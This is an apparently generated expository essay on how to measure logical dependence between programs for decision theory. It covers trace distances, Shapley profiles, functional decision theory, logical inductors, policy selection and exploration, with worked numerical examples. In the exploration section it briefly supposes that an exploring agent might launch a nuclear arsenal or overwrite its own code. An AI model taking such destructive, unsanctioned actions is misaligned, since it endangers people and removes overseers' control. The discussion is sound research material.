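Here d measures how much two tapes differ, and γ is a discount that gives less weight to earlier steps. The sum stops at the start of the shorter program. A distance of 0 means the closest possible relation.

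In the following example, d is the number of cells that differ, and γ is 1/2. A fills a blank tape of three cells from left to right.

| Program | Tape at the start and after each step | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 000, 100, 110, 111 | 0 |
| A, after waiting for one step | 000, 000, 100, 110, 111 | 0 |
| A's mirror image | 000, 001, 011, 111 | 0.78 |
| A, then a routine that flips every cell | 000, 100, 110, 111, 110, 100, 000 | 3.68 |

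For the mirror image, the final tapes are equal. One step earlier, 110 and 011 differ in two cells, and so do 100 and 001 the step before that. S is therefore 2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.5, and the distance is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 0.78. Programs with equal outputs are always less than 1 apart, so 0.78 is large for two programs that do the same thing in opposite directions. niplav counts this as a fault. Another fault is that anyone who calculates the distance has to run both programs first, so a player would learn both outputs before choosing.

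The last row shows a problem with using the measure to make decisions. The fourth program runs A in full and then reverses the result, so its output depends completely on A's. niplav agrees that a player has more control over such a program than over one that reaches the same output in an unrelated way, but accepts the ranking for now. A reader commenting on the post asks why the measure should be a distance, since correlations can be positive, negative or zero. Because a distance has no sign, it cannot replace Δ in the condition bΔ > c, and the formula gives no threshold below which cooperation is the better choice.

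### Finding which cells matter

niplav's second formula compares which parts of the tape affect the result. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. Members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the team's result on joining. The Shapley value is a member's average credit over every possible order of joining.

In this case the members are the cells of the tape at a given step, and a cell joins by flipping to the opposite value. To find the effect of flipping some cells, we pause the program, flip them, let the program finish and read one chosen bit of the output. This gives a profile for each step, with one Shapley value per cell. niplav then rearranges the cells of one tape to match the other program's profiles as closely as possible, using the same rearrangement at every step:

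distance = (1 if the output bits differ, otherwise 0) + 1 − exp(−total difference between profiles)

Reversing the tape makes A and its mirror image match. But niplav thinks that allowing any rearrangement of the tape is too permissive, because it can also match programs that are intuitively quite different. Penalizing rearrangements that need many swaps would unfairly penalize the mirror image. Two programs also come out as very different if one computes the left half of its output first and the other computes the right half first, even when they compute each half in much the same way. niplav knows of no way to fix this without "even more ugly hacks".

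The profiles can also miss how a program uses its cells. Suppose two cells both contain 0 and the rest of the program combines them into one output bit.

| Rest of the program | Output if one cell flips | Output if both flip | Shapley value of each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At this step, the profile does not distinguish OR from AND, nor does it distinguish a program that uses both cells from one that ignores them. Profiles also take a lot of computation, because with 30 cells there are more than a billion sets of cells to flip at every step.

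### Dependence through a third computation

Another commenter on niplav's post argues that two programs coordinate by following the decisions of a third program, which is identical for both, rather than by controlling each other. The commenter calls this third program a "contract" and gives social norms as an example. Two agents can follow many contracts at once, each with a small influence on what they do.

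For A and B, the obvious contract is the main routine that the programmer kept. Sharing this routine explains why their outputs are related although neither causes the other. It is enough to check whether both programs follow the routine, without comparing every step. The routine may be much simpler than either program, so A might understand it well without understanding the rest of B.

The shared computation is hard to find. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask how an agent could recognize its own algorithm in an opponent that is written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. Recognizing perfect copies would not be enough, because an opponent can depend on the agent's algorithm without being a copy of it. Their example is an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Other programs may be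 correlated with the agent without referring to it.

### Evidence and influence

The structural view gets its main support from cases where an action is evidence for something that it does not influence. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that invests in companies and gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher asks for $100 million, explaining the whole arrangement, in just two cases:

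- there is no scandal and the agent will pay
- there is a scandal and the agent will refuse

Once the request arrives, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal. An agent that follows evidential decision theory therefore expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. But paying does not prevent scandals. On average, an agent that would pay loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150, or $100.2 million, while one that would refuse loses 0.004 × 150, or $0.6 million.

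A defender of credences can appeal to updatelessness, because before the request arrived, the agent's willingness to pay was not evidence about the scandal. That gives the right result here, but Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that separates evidence from influence directly. In their functional decision theory, an agent asks what would happen if its decision function had a different output, and imagines changes only in things that depend on that output. The researcher's prediction depends on it but the scandal does not, so the agent refuses to pay.

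A summary of the post *dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* proposes telling the two apart by checking whether the correlation survives when someone chooses the agent's source code. An accurate prediction will match whatever code the agent runs, but a correlation that existed only because certain kinds of agent tended to have certain kinds of code would disappear.

### What a logical counterfactual requires

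Functional decision theory needs logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a program's output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph of which outputs depend on which to supply these counterfactuals. They do not explain how to construct the graph, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add that a full version of the theory also needs a notion of similarity. Because the theory takes the graph and the notion of similarity as inputs, we cannot use it to measure how strongly A and B depend on each other.

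In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that we have any good model for supposing a mathematical falsehood. Because everything follows from a contradiction, a useful counterfactual has to keep some mathematical facts and give up others. Schwarz asks, for example, whether supposing that a decision function gives a different output in one problem should leave its outputs in other problems unchanged.

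Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks that the problem is solvable and rarely affects people. Someone who is unsure which decision procedure they use can treat using a different one as an ordinary possibility and ask what would happen. A program that knows its own code cannot avoid the problem this way. Kocurek reviews several existing theories for these cases, but suspects that no single graph or ordering of possibilities works everywhere and suggests developing different ones for different applications. If so, the graph will depend partly on its purpose, which weakens the claim that dependence is the same for every observer.

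### What credences leave open

The credence view cannot simply supply the missing graph. Suppose someone guesses heads and a coin lands tails. If they had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. This answer holds the coin fixed. If we instead hold fixed whether the guess and the coin differ, the coin would have landed heads. We reject the second answer because we know how coins work. Our credences about the outcomes don't rule it out, because if the guess and the coin are independent and each is equally likely to be heads or tails, the guess is also independent of whether they differ.

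The same choice arises for A and the letter-counting program C if a reasoner gives each a credence of 1/2 and treats them as independent. Suppose that in another game A cooperates and C defects.

| | A | C | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outputs | cooperates | defects | yes |
| Change A, hold C fixed | defects | defects | no |
| Change A, hold the difference fixed | defects | cooperates | yes |

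Reasoners can agree on every credence about A and C without settling whether C's output would change if A's did. This does not matter for some decisions. Averaged over C's two possible outputs, C has a 1/2 chance of cooperating whether or not its output would change, so the expected payoff is the same.

It matters more when the outputs are correlated. In the earlier case, A and B each follow a shared routine 80% of the time, which gives a Δ of 0.36. Changing A's output alone has no effect on B, but changing which action the routine favors changes each program's chance of cooperating by 0.6. With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperating is a mistake if A's choice changes only A's output. If A's choice amounts to choosing which action the routine favors, however, favoring cooperation gains A an average of 0.6 × (2 − 1) = 0.6.

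A different pair of programs produces the same credences about the outputs. Suppose A is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and B predicts A and matches it 68% of the time. Δ is again 0.36, but now changing only A's output changes B's chance of cooperating by 0.36.

Credences about more facts can help tell the two pairs apart. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post that tries to define logical causation, proposes checking which facts become independent once others are known. If A and B share a routine, A's output gives no further information about B's once we know what the routine favors. If B predicts A, A's output may still give information about B's. The post admits that several graphs can fit the same credences, but expects that related facts will usually be enough in practice to identify the right one. Such tests do not settle the coin case, because the guess is independent both of the coin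 and of whether the guess and the coin differ, so someone still has to decide which facts to treat as basic.

*Operationalizing FDT* also suggests a measure that works even for someone who knows both programs' outputs. Two facts are related if their shortest proofs share structure. If the shortest proofs of A's output and B's output each take 1,000 lines, and a single proof of both takes 1,200, the two proofs have about 800 lines in common. A comment on the post points out that this measure detects only positive dependence. A proof about A can never make B's output harder to prove, so a program that always does the opposite of A would seem as closely related to A as a copy.

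### Choices on both sides

Defenders of credences reply that structural measures also require choices. The trace formula depends on the choice of machine, the way tapes are compared and the discount, γ. The distance between A and its mirror image is 0.20 when γ is 0.1, 0.78 when it is 0.5 and 0.98 when it is 1. Proof lengths depend on the language of the proofs. Someone drawing a graph must also choose a level of description, since the same program can be described as routines, individual instructions or electrical signals.

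They also argue that structure affects a rational choice only by changing someone's credences. For example, the exact copies that had not compared their listings could not use the code they shared. Huber goes further in *Intervening is Conditioning* and argues that probabilities after an intervention can count as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Credences could then express influence as well as evidence. But Huber begins with a causal model that already specifies how the variables affect one another, so the account still needs a source for that structure.

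The choices in the trace formula are more arbitrary than those behind a good reasoner's credences. A reasoner with bad credences loses bets or makes larger errors than a rival, whereas no failed prediction could show that γ should have been 0.1 instead of 0.5. Rewriting a program for a different machine can also change its distance from other programs without changing its output on any input.

The choice of a shared routine is easier to defend because we can test it. We can replace the main routine in both A and B, run the programs again and see whether both outputs change. The result does not depend on anyone's credences, and it distinguishes a shared routine from a coincidence like C's letter count. To turn such results into a single number, we must decide which replacement routines to try and in which games, so a structural measure faces the same reference-class problem as the optimal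 estimator.

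## How much computation the reasoner should be allowed

The value of a credence-based measure depends on when the reasoner stops calculating, unlike the result of a test on the two programs' code. A little more computation can change Δ enough to reverse a player's decision.

### One pair of programs at growing budgets

Suppose A outputs a bit that takes a long calculation to find, where 1 means "cooperate". B outputs the same bit, except that a second long calculation, unrelated to the first, flips it in one case in ten. The reasoner starts with a credence of 1/2 in each value of A's bit. The table shows what happens as its compute budget grows.

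| What the reasoner has done | Credence that the outputs match | Δ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read both programs without noticing the link | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Noticed that B reuses A's bit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Finished the flip calculation and found no flip | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Finished the flip calculation and found a flip | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Computed A's bit as well | 1 or 0 | undefined | 0 |

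With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation requires a Δ above 1/3. Although the programs stay the same throughout, a player who consulted this reasoner would defect at first and cooperate once the reasoner noticed the link. After the flip calculation, the reasoner could advise either cooperation or defection, and after the last step there would be no Δ to consult.

The reasoner can anticipate some of these changes. Once it has noticed the link, it expects Δ to become 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, which average to its present value of 0.8. The jump from 0 to 0.8 is different. The reasoner had treated the outputs as unrelated only because it had missed the link, and it can never be sure that it isn't still missing something.

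The order in which the reasoner does its computations also matters, as it did when two markets received theorems in different orders. If the reasoner computed A's bit before the flip, Δ would go straight from 0.8 to undefined.

### Choosing a policy early and applying it late

A player wants as much information as possible, but too much of it removes the correlation that makes cooperation worthwhile. A proposal by Abram Demski, posting as abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, deals with this by using two stages of the same reasoner. The agent makes its nth decision as follows:

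1. It runs a logical inductor to an early stage, f(n), which is much smaller than n. For example, f(n) could be log n.
2. It uses the early prices to estimate how well each available policy would do, given that the agent adopts it, and picks the best. A policy is a program that takes the full list of stage-n prices and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor to stage n and gives those prices to the chosen policy.

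The early state can leave decisions to the later state by choosing the policy "take whichever action has the highest expected value at stage n", rather than working out every action itself. It needs a different policy only where it expects the later information to do harm.

Sentences about n may be too long to have a price at stage f(n). The early state therefore estimates the value of a policy for an unspecified x that satisfies f(x) = f(n), and the policy uses the actual n later. The set of policies also has to grow slowly, because when there are many policies, the one with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated. If the set grows slowly enough, traders can correct this by betting against every policy whose estimate is near the highest.

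The policy can be chosen at a very early stage. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, a decision on day 1,048,576 depends on a policy chosen with the prices of day 20. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, only 20 traders have entered the market by then. The trader that was good at spotting shared routines but was 50th on the list could not influence the choice of policy until day 2⁵⁰, which is more than a quadrillion.

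### A predictor that the agent can simulate

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take both the closed box and an open box containing $100. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Agent Simulates Predictor is a version in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The predictor runs a logical inductor to stage g(n), which is less than n.

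Let Δ be the agent's credence that the closed box is full if it takes only that box, minus its credence that the closed box is full if it takes both. Taking one box is better when 1,000,000 × Δ > 100, so a Δ just above 0.0001 is enough. But by stage n the agent has worked out whether the predictor filled the box, so Δ is 0 and the agent takes both. Over many rounds the predictor learns to expect this and leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $100.

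If f(n) is well before g(n), the inductor has not yet computed the prediction at stage f(n), but its prices can still reflect the fact that the predictor has time to repeat the early calculation and find out which policy the agent chooses. Δ is then close to 1, so the agent selects a policy of taking only the closed box and receives $1 million. If f(n) came after g(n), the inductor would already have computed the prediction by stage f(n), and the agent would again receive $100.

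The agent can do slightly better against some predictors. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident, the agent can take the closed box alone just over 95% of the time and take both boxes otherwise. This adds almost $5 to its average winnings.

Stopping early does not work for every kind of reasoner. A comment on *Predictable Exploration*, a post that sketched the two-stage idea before *Policy Selection*, discusses proof-based agents facing a predictor with stronger axioms. Such an agent would have to decide early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's proofs are sound. According to the comment, a single proof length is very unlikely to allow both. A logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger system, so a suitable range of stages probably exists for it.

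### A bet on a logical coin

In counterfactual mugging, an accurate predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $10, yet agents with a policy of paying gain an average of $45 over the two outcomes, as *UDT1.01*, a series of posts on decisions with limited computing power, points out.

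The logical version replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, with an even digit counting as tails. Let r be the agent's credence that the digit is even. A policy of paying has the higher expected value when 100(1 − r) > 10r, so the agent should pay if r is below 10/11. If the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n), r is 1/2 and the agent selects a policy of paying. By stage n, r may be 1. The agent's willingness to pay is still related to what Omega would have done had the digit been odd, but an agent with r = 1 gives an odd digit zero credence.

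A slower-growing f lets the agent accept such bets on easier digits. But the agent then chooses policies using cruder prices and takes longer to reach sensible ones. abramdemski considers this a real trade-off and admits that policy selection provides no way to decide how fast f should grow.

Sometimes no f is slow enough. Suppose that a creator reads an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. Planting leaves the agent worse off than not planting, but better off than never existing. If the agent chooses its policy from an early state, in which it does not yet know whether it exists, it will choose to plant. But if the inductor starts with axioms about the agent, it may be able to infer from the first day that the agent exists, and then the agent no longer has a reason to plant.

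### Why there is no prior to return to

An ordinary Bayesian agent can handle counterfactual mugging by using its prior, the credences it had before any observations, to choose a policy. A logical inductor cannot do this because it has no original set of prices that would yield its later prices when conditioned on observations. Its prices change because traders have had more time to calculate.

The loss can be large. Suppose an agent sees a random bit that a powerful predictor does not, and then takes either 5 or 10 points. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives a bonus of up to 100 points, in proportion to the predictor's credence that the agent takes 5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1. If the predictor foresees this, the agent averages (5 + 110)/2 = 57.5 points. An agent that chooses after seeing the bit always takes 10, and so averages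 10 points, because there is no bonus to earn when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 the agent can no longer affect what it does when the bit is 0.

Policy selection uses a logical inductor's early prices in place of a prior, but they are a poor substitute. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call such an agent's prior "terrible" because early prices can be almost anything. They add that a policy has to respond to the full list of later prices, but a sentence stating that list is far longer than any sentence that has an early price.

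*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* describes an attempt to use a universal inductor as the prior instead. A universal inductor predicts strings of bits and favors strings that short programs can produce. It was meant to remain uncertain about a digit of π, so that it could be used to reason about the digit being different. The attempt failed because a short program can print π, while a string that matches π for a long time and then differs needs a longer program. A powerful universal inductor that has seen the early digits therefore assigns high probability to the correct later ones.

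Sam Eisenstat's unpublished work on Bayesian logical induction, which Demski and colleagues describe, has been more successful. The logical induction criterion does not constrain the prices of very long sentences, so Eisenstat sets these prices to make each day's changes look like a Bayesian update on the observation "today's price list is Q". Today's price for a sentence must then equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by the credence in each possible price list. For example, if "A cooperates" has a price of 0.6 today and will have a price of either 0.9 or 0.4 tomorrow, the credences in the two lists must be 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, because 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6.

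The early state then has credences about the later price lists that a policy must respond to. But the equation also has a useless solution in which the inductor is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Any change would then force it to update on an event to which it had given zero credence. Demski and colleagues conclude that the theory needs further constraints on the prices of long sentences, but they have only conjectures about which would be enough.

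### Early states that answer questions on demand

The number of policies is another obstacle. With two possible observations and two actions in each of ten rounds, an agent may have to act in 1,023 different situations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, too many to compare in advance. The series by Diffractor (2024) includes an attempt to let a later state consult the early one about a particular situation when it arises, which would help.

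The early state needs some time to think, but too much would let it work out answers it is not supposed to know. One solution is to make thinking time proportional to the length of the question. The position of the trillionth digit of π takes 13 characters to write and that of the quadrillionth takes 16, so the early state gets only slightly more time for the later digit, and not nearly enough to compute either one. The agent would therefore accept Omega's bet. But if Omega bet on whether 206,892,346 is even, the early state would know the answer at once and refuse to pay.

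This rule separates easy questions from hard ones without anyone having to choose f case by case, but where it separates them depends on notation. If Omega writes "the billionth digit" as a billion strokes, the question is so long that the early state may have time to compute the digit, and the same bet then gets a different answer.

An inductor that works on demand also needs a new kind of market, because the standard one has to find all its prices together. In the new market, a sentence's price depends only on prices from the same day or earlier for sentences of the same length or shorter, so answering a question requires only finitely many prices. Traders carry money from shorter sentences to longer ones. But a trader who bets on extremely long sentences may wait a very long time to be paid, so on most days few traders are correcting those prices. An early state's answers about very distant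 questions are still likely to be bad. Diffractor planned ten posts, with a decision algorithm in the eighth, but the series page lists five.

### Rules for choosing the budget

abramdemski doubts that any budget is the right one. An agent can look at a decision problem from different levels of processing power, and each gives a different picture of what depends on what. None of them is marked out by its "correctness", although some have most of the properties that people would want. On this account, the correlation between A and B has no value until someone specifies a budget. Anyone who disagrees needs a rule for choosing one.

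The simplest rule is to give the reasoner the deciding agent's full budget. A commenter on *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* defends a version of this rule, in which agents ignore some observations but always act on the results of their own calculations, so that thinking clearly never puts them at a disadvantage by their own standards. The commenter accepts that such agents lose when the coin is logical, but expects these cases to be rare. One reply is that equivalent situations could arise whenever agents bargain. The rule also costs the agent $999,900 in Agent Simulates Predictor, and if A and B have different amounts of time, it gives them different values of Δ for the same pair of programs.

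Using the predictor's budget avoids that loss. A variation on counterfactual mugging by Demski and colleagues supports the same rule. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. After ten tails in a row, the chance of another tail is 11/12, which is above the limit of 10/11. The agent should use these tosses and refuse to pay if Omega asks what the agent would do after seeing them, but should ignore them and pay if Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen. In both cases the agent does best by relying on the same information as the predictor.

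The rule is harder to apply to A and B, because each may be predicting the other. Suppose A can run for a thousand steps and B for a million. If each used the other's budget, A's Δ would come from a million steps of reasoning, more than A can carry out, and B's would come from a thousand. Using the smaller budget for both would give a single number, but a third program that predicted them might have an even smaller budget. Two programs that share a routine but don't examine each other have no predictor.

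A different approach is to go back to a time when the reasoner did not know the outputs. *Operationalizing FDT* suggests rewinding a logical inductor this way, because known outputs don't show which facts depend on which. Rewinding guarantees that Δ exists but does not fix its value. In the example with the flipped bit, if we measure Δ at the last moment before the reasoner knows A's output, it is 1 or −1 if the reasoner has already done the flip calculation, and 0.8 if it has not.

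Richard Ngo, commenting on abramdemski's post, asks why the agent shouldn't use an even earlier stage. The agent would run the inductor to stage f(f(n)) and use those prices to decide how to choose the policy at stage f(n). If f is the base-2 logarithm and n is about a million, the agent would use prices from stage 4 to decide how to choose the policy at stage 20. Demski replies that the agent should ideally respect human intuitions about which information to set aside. An agent that sets aside too much may give up control to beings that people do not think exist, while one that sets aside too little may miss chances to cooperate with similar agents elsewhere.

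*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives an example of the first danger. An agent's early credences might include a world where lizards reward agents for refusing counterfactual muggings in other worlds. An ordinary agent drops this hypothesis when no lizards appear, but one that keeps acting on its early credences may keep refusing forever. Some commenters think that opposite hypotheses, in which the lizards punish refusal, could cancel the effect, but nothing ensures that they balance.

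Martín Soto, also replying to Ngo, agrees that extra levels can help in particular cases but argues that the trade-off remains, because an earlier selector is better protected from harmful information but more likely to make silly choices. To know exactly which information to use, an agent must either have already thought about all of it or have started with the right credences by luck. Soto concludes that the problem has no fully general solution, though some choices of f may work well in the actual world.

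### Whether Δ settles over a range of budgets

The remaining option is to report Δ as a curve over all budgets instead of choosing one. Anyone who runs the same reasoner will get the same curve, and it shows how much a decision depends on when the reasoner stops. But a player still needs a single number to compare with c/b, and the curve gives one only if it has a plateau, a wide range of budgets over which Δ hardly changes.

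Even then, there may be several plateaus. Suppose that noticing the link between A and B takes a thousand steps, the flip calculation takes a million, and A's bit takes a billion. If there is no flip, Δ is 0 up to a thousand steps, 0.8 up to a million and 1 up to a billion. The plateau at 1 is by far the longest in steps, but all three are the same length when measured in tenfold increases of the budget. *Predictable Exploration* recommends making each decision at the earliest stage where an agent can do so sensibly, which might favor 0.8, but says it is unclear what "sensible" should mean.

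Some cases from cryptography have an obvious plateau. When A and B use hidden bits of the same string, Kosoy's results give a Δ of 1, 1/2 or 0 for every efficient estimator accurate enough to count as optimal. This stops holding only when a reasoner has enough time to find the string. The gap between an efficient estimator's budget and the budget needed to find the string grows without limit as the string gets longer, so the choice of scale hardly matters.

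It is also easy to design a pair with no wide plateau. For example, B could output A's bit after putting it through five separate calculations. Each calculation takes ten times as long as the one before and flips the bit in one case in ten. Once the reasoner has noticed the link, Δ is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328. If it finishes the calculations in order and finds no flips, Δ rises to 0.41, 0.51, 0.64, 0.8 and then 1. Each flip it finds reverses the sign of Δ. Until the last calculation is done, Δ never stays the same through more than a tenfold increase in the budget. With b = 3 and c = 1, the advice changes at the first step, when Δ rises from 0.328, just below 1/3, to 0.41.

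Both pairs are artificial, so neither shows what to expect of programs people write in practice. A theorem about a natural family would be much more informative, for example one about all pairs that share a main routine and differ in one short rewritten part. A proof would have to show that, for most such pairs, Δ settles soon after a good reasoner has understood the code and stays nearly constant until the reasoner can compute an output. People could then quote Δ for those pairs without a budget. A counterexample would be a natural family in which Δ keeps changing for typical pairs, as it does for the chain of flips, so that every value of Δ in that family would need a stated budget.

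## Whether credences about actions not taken can be trusted

Extra computation does not provide evidence about an action that the player never takes. In any one game, A takes only one of the two actions that Δ compares. Traders get refunds on bets conditional on the other action, so the game does not correct those prices. If A defects in every game, the market can keep assigning almost any probabilities to what B would have done if A had cooperated, and Δ depends on those probabilities.

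### An agent that takes $5 forever

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, gives an example in which credences about actions not taken go badly wrong. In every round, an agent takes either $5 or $10, and its utility is the dollar amount divided by 10. It asks a logical inductor for the expected utility of each action, conditional on taking it. If the expected utility is higher for $5, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

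Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and spends it on conditional contracts. These purchases keep the expected utility of taking $5 near 0.5 and the expected utility of taking $10 near 0. No other trader has enough money to move the prices.

| | If the agent takes $5 | If the agent takes $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0 |
| True utility | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the agent does | takes it | never takes it |
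| Wealthy trader's result | breaks even | gets a refund |

The agent takes $5 because 0.5 is more than 0. The trader's bets about $5 were accurate and its bets about $10 never count, so it has all its money back for the next round and can do the same again. (If results arrive late, it can use the trick on a sparser series of rounds.)

A trader could distort Δ in the same way. Suppose B always matches A, but nobody has proved this, and a wealthy trader keeps the credence that B cooperates, given that A cooperates, near 0. A defects and so does B, so the credence that B cooperates, given that A defects, is also near 0. Δ is then about 0 even though the programs always match, and A keeps defecting. Because A never cooperates, the games never contradict either credence.

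One commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested giving money to traders who would keep the probability of each action above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat replied that this would not hurt the wealthy trader, who loses money only if the agent actually takes $10 sometimes, regardless of the probability the market assigns to that action.

### What proofs can repair

Eisenstat also pointed out that an inductor avoids this particular trap if it gives probability 1 to everything proved so far and keeps its other prices logically consistent with that. The agent's utility is defined as its dollars divided by 10, so "if the agent takes $10, its utility is 1" has a short proof. Once this is proved, the inductor will expect a utility of 1 from taking $10.

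Even the standard algorithm may avoid taking the $5 forever. *passing troll bridge*, a 2018 post, notes that the algorithm's budget rule limits a trader's orders only when the trader could lose money. Buying a proved sentence is risk-free, so once a proof about the $10 appears, a small trader can order enough shares to overwhelm the wealthy one. The post concludes that the argument for taking $5 forever is invalid as it stands, but it also suggests that someone who controlled the order of the proofs could probably make any logical inductor settle on either action.

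In the remaining cases, an agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience. Eisenstat regards these cases as the real target of the example. A and B are such a case because nobody has proved how their outputs are related. A theorem that the programs always match would push Δ to 1, but no such theorem separates a Δ of 0.5 from a Δ of 0.

### Exploration

The usual remedy is exploration, which means deliberately taking each available action now and then to learn its results. Garrabrant's exploring agent checks the following rules in order, where ε is a small number such as 0.01:

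1. If the price of "the agent takes $5" is below ε, take $5.
2. If the price of "the agent takes $10" is below ε, take $10.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility.

Whenever the market assigns too low a probability to the agent taking an action, the agent takes it. Traders can't reliably predict these exploration rounds, since any price that ruled out exploration would trigger it.

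The wealthy trader now loses money for its mistake. Suppose that in each round it sells, for 1 cent, a contract that pays $1 if taking $10 gives a utility of 1. In 1,000 rounds, the agent might take the $10 as exploration about ten times. The trader loses 99 cents each time, or $9.90 in total, and earns nothing in the other rounds because those contracts are refunded. Eventually the trader runs out of money, and the agent learns to take $10 in almost every round.

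Exploration can be dangerous, however. *Musings on Exploration*, another post from 2018, points out that an agent that keeps exploring will eventually try actions such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting its own code. If the agent explores less often, its estimates get worse. If A explores cooperation in ten of 1,000 games, and B cooperates with probability 0.8 when A does, A's estimate of that probability will typically be off by about 0.13. With b = 3 and c = 1, an error of that size could easily move Δ across the threshold of 1/3.

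An agent that explores less and less often may stop exploring altogether. According to *a difficulty with density zero exploration*, an agent isn't guaranteed to explore infinitely often if its rate of exploration falls as 1/n and the results arrive rarely. The usual guarantee relies on traders who profit by betting against exploration that never happens, but these traders could build up unlimited debts while they wait to be paid.

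A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* replies that most of the useful exploration happens in simpler versions of the agent, which it can simulate. A player could then learn about a choice it makes only once. But its Δ would depend partly on what happened to other programs and on whether they resemble it closely enough.

### Why an exploring player learns to defect

Exploration works for the $5 and $10 because the reward depends only on what the agent takes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can also matter why the agent acts as it does. Garrabrant considers an agent that follows evidential decision theory against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Suppose B does whatever it expects A to do, but cannot foresee when A will explore. With b = 3 and c = 1, A's payoffs are:

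| A's usual action | B's action | A's payoff if it cooperates | A's payoff if it defects | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | cooperates | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | defects | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If A usually cooperates, B cooperates even in the rounds where A explores defection. A learns that defecting gives it a payoff 1 higher and starts to defect. B gradually comes to expect this and defects too. When A explores cooperation now, it gets −1, which reinforces its belief that cooperating is a mistake. A would be better off in the first row, but exploration only compares the two actions within the same row.

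Garrabrant shows the same effect without a second player. Let P be the inductor's own price for "the agent takes $5", and let the agent's utility be

U = (A + 100P)/1000,

where A is now the number of dollars it takes. The agent gets a small reward for taking $10 and a much larger one for being expected to take $5. With ε = 0.01, the possible utilities are:

| Usual action | P | Utility of taking $5 | Utility of taking $10 |
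|---|---|---|---|
| Take $5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| Take $10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

Taking $10 is better by 0.005 in both rows, so the agent learns to take it and gets 0.011 in most rounds. An agent that reliably took $5 would get 0.104. P is already fixed when the agent chooses, and exploring does not change it.

If a predictor could foresee exploration, P could be 1 whenever the agent took $5 and 0 whenever it took $10. The utilities would then be 0.105 and 0.010, and an exploring agent would learn to take $5 instead. Exploration can therefore detect whether something tracks A's actual output, but not whether it tracks the reasoning that usually produces that output, because an explored action does not come from that reasoning.

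### When players' moves stop being evidence

*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, also from 2018, examines what happens when logical inductors of similar strength play the same game many times. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no player who knows the pattern and their own assigned action could gain by switching, if the others kept to theirs. Drivers who obey a traffic light are an example. The argument adapts Foster and Vohra's *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997):

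1. Sort the days into groups on which the inductor has nearly the same prices for the possible outcomes.
2. Within each group, the prices come to match how often the outcomes occur.
3. Apart from exploration, a player's action on each day is its best response to that day's prices.
4. An action that is best for each of several beliefs about the opponent is also best for their average. So, over all the days on which a player takes an action, that action is the best response to what the opponent did on those days.

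The last step requires "no subjective dependencies", meaning that in the long run, conditioning on a player's own move no longer changes its credences about the opponent's move. For A and B, this means that Δ tends to 0. The only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so both players would end up defecting. But the argument relies on an unproved assumption that the dependence disappears. A commenter asks whether anyone can prove this even for the basic case of two perfectly symmetric players.

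The assumption fails when one player is much stronger. Suppose a player chooses heads or tails and wins 1 if the opponent chooses differently. If both choose heads, the player gets 0.1, and if both choose tails, it gets nothing. The opponent wants to match and can predict which action the player's calculations favor, but not when the player will explore. The player therefore wins nothing when it chooses tails deliberately, but wins 1 when it chooses tails while exploring, because the opponent expected heads.

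If tails earned less than 0.1 on average, the player would choose it only when exploring, and the average would rise. If it earned more, the player would choose it deliberately, and the average would fall. The average therefore settles at 0.1, so one in ten choices of tails fools the opponent. The opponent chooses tails 90% of the time when the player does, and almost never when the player chooses heads, so the conditional difference is about 0.9.

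With a consolation prize of 0.3, the same reasoning gives a difference of 0.7, although the opponent's program has not changed. The difference depends on what share of the player's choices of tails are exploratory rather than deliberate, and the payoffs determine that share.

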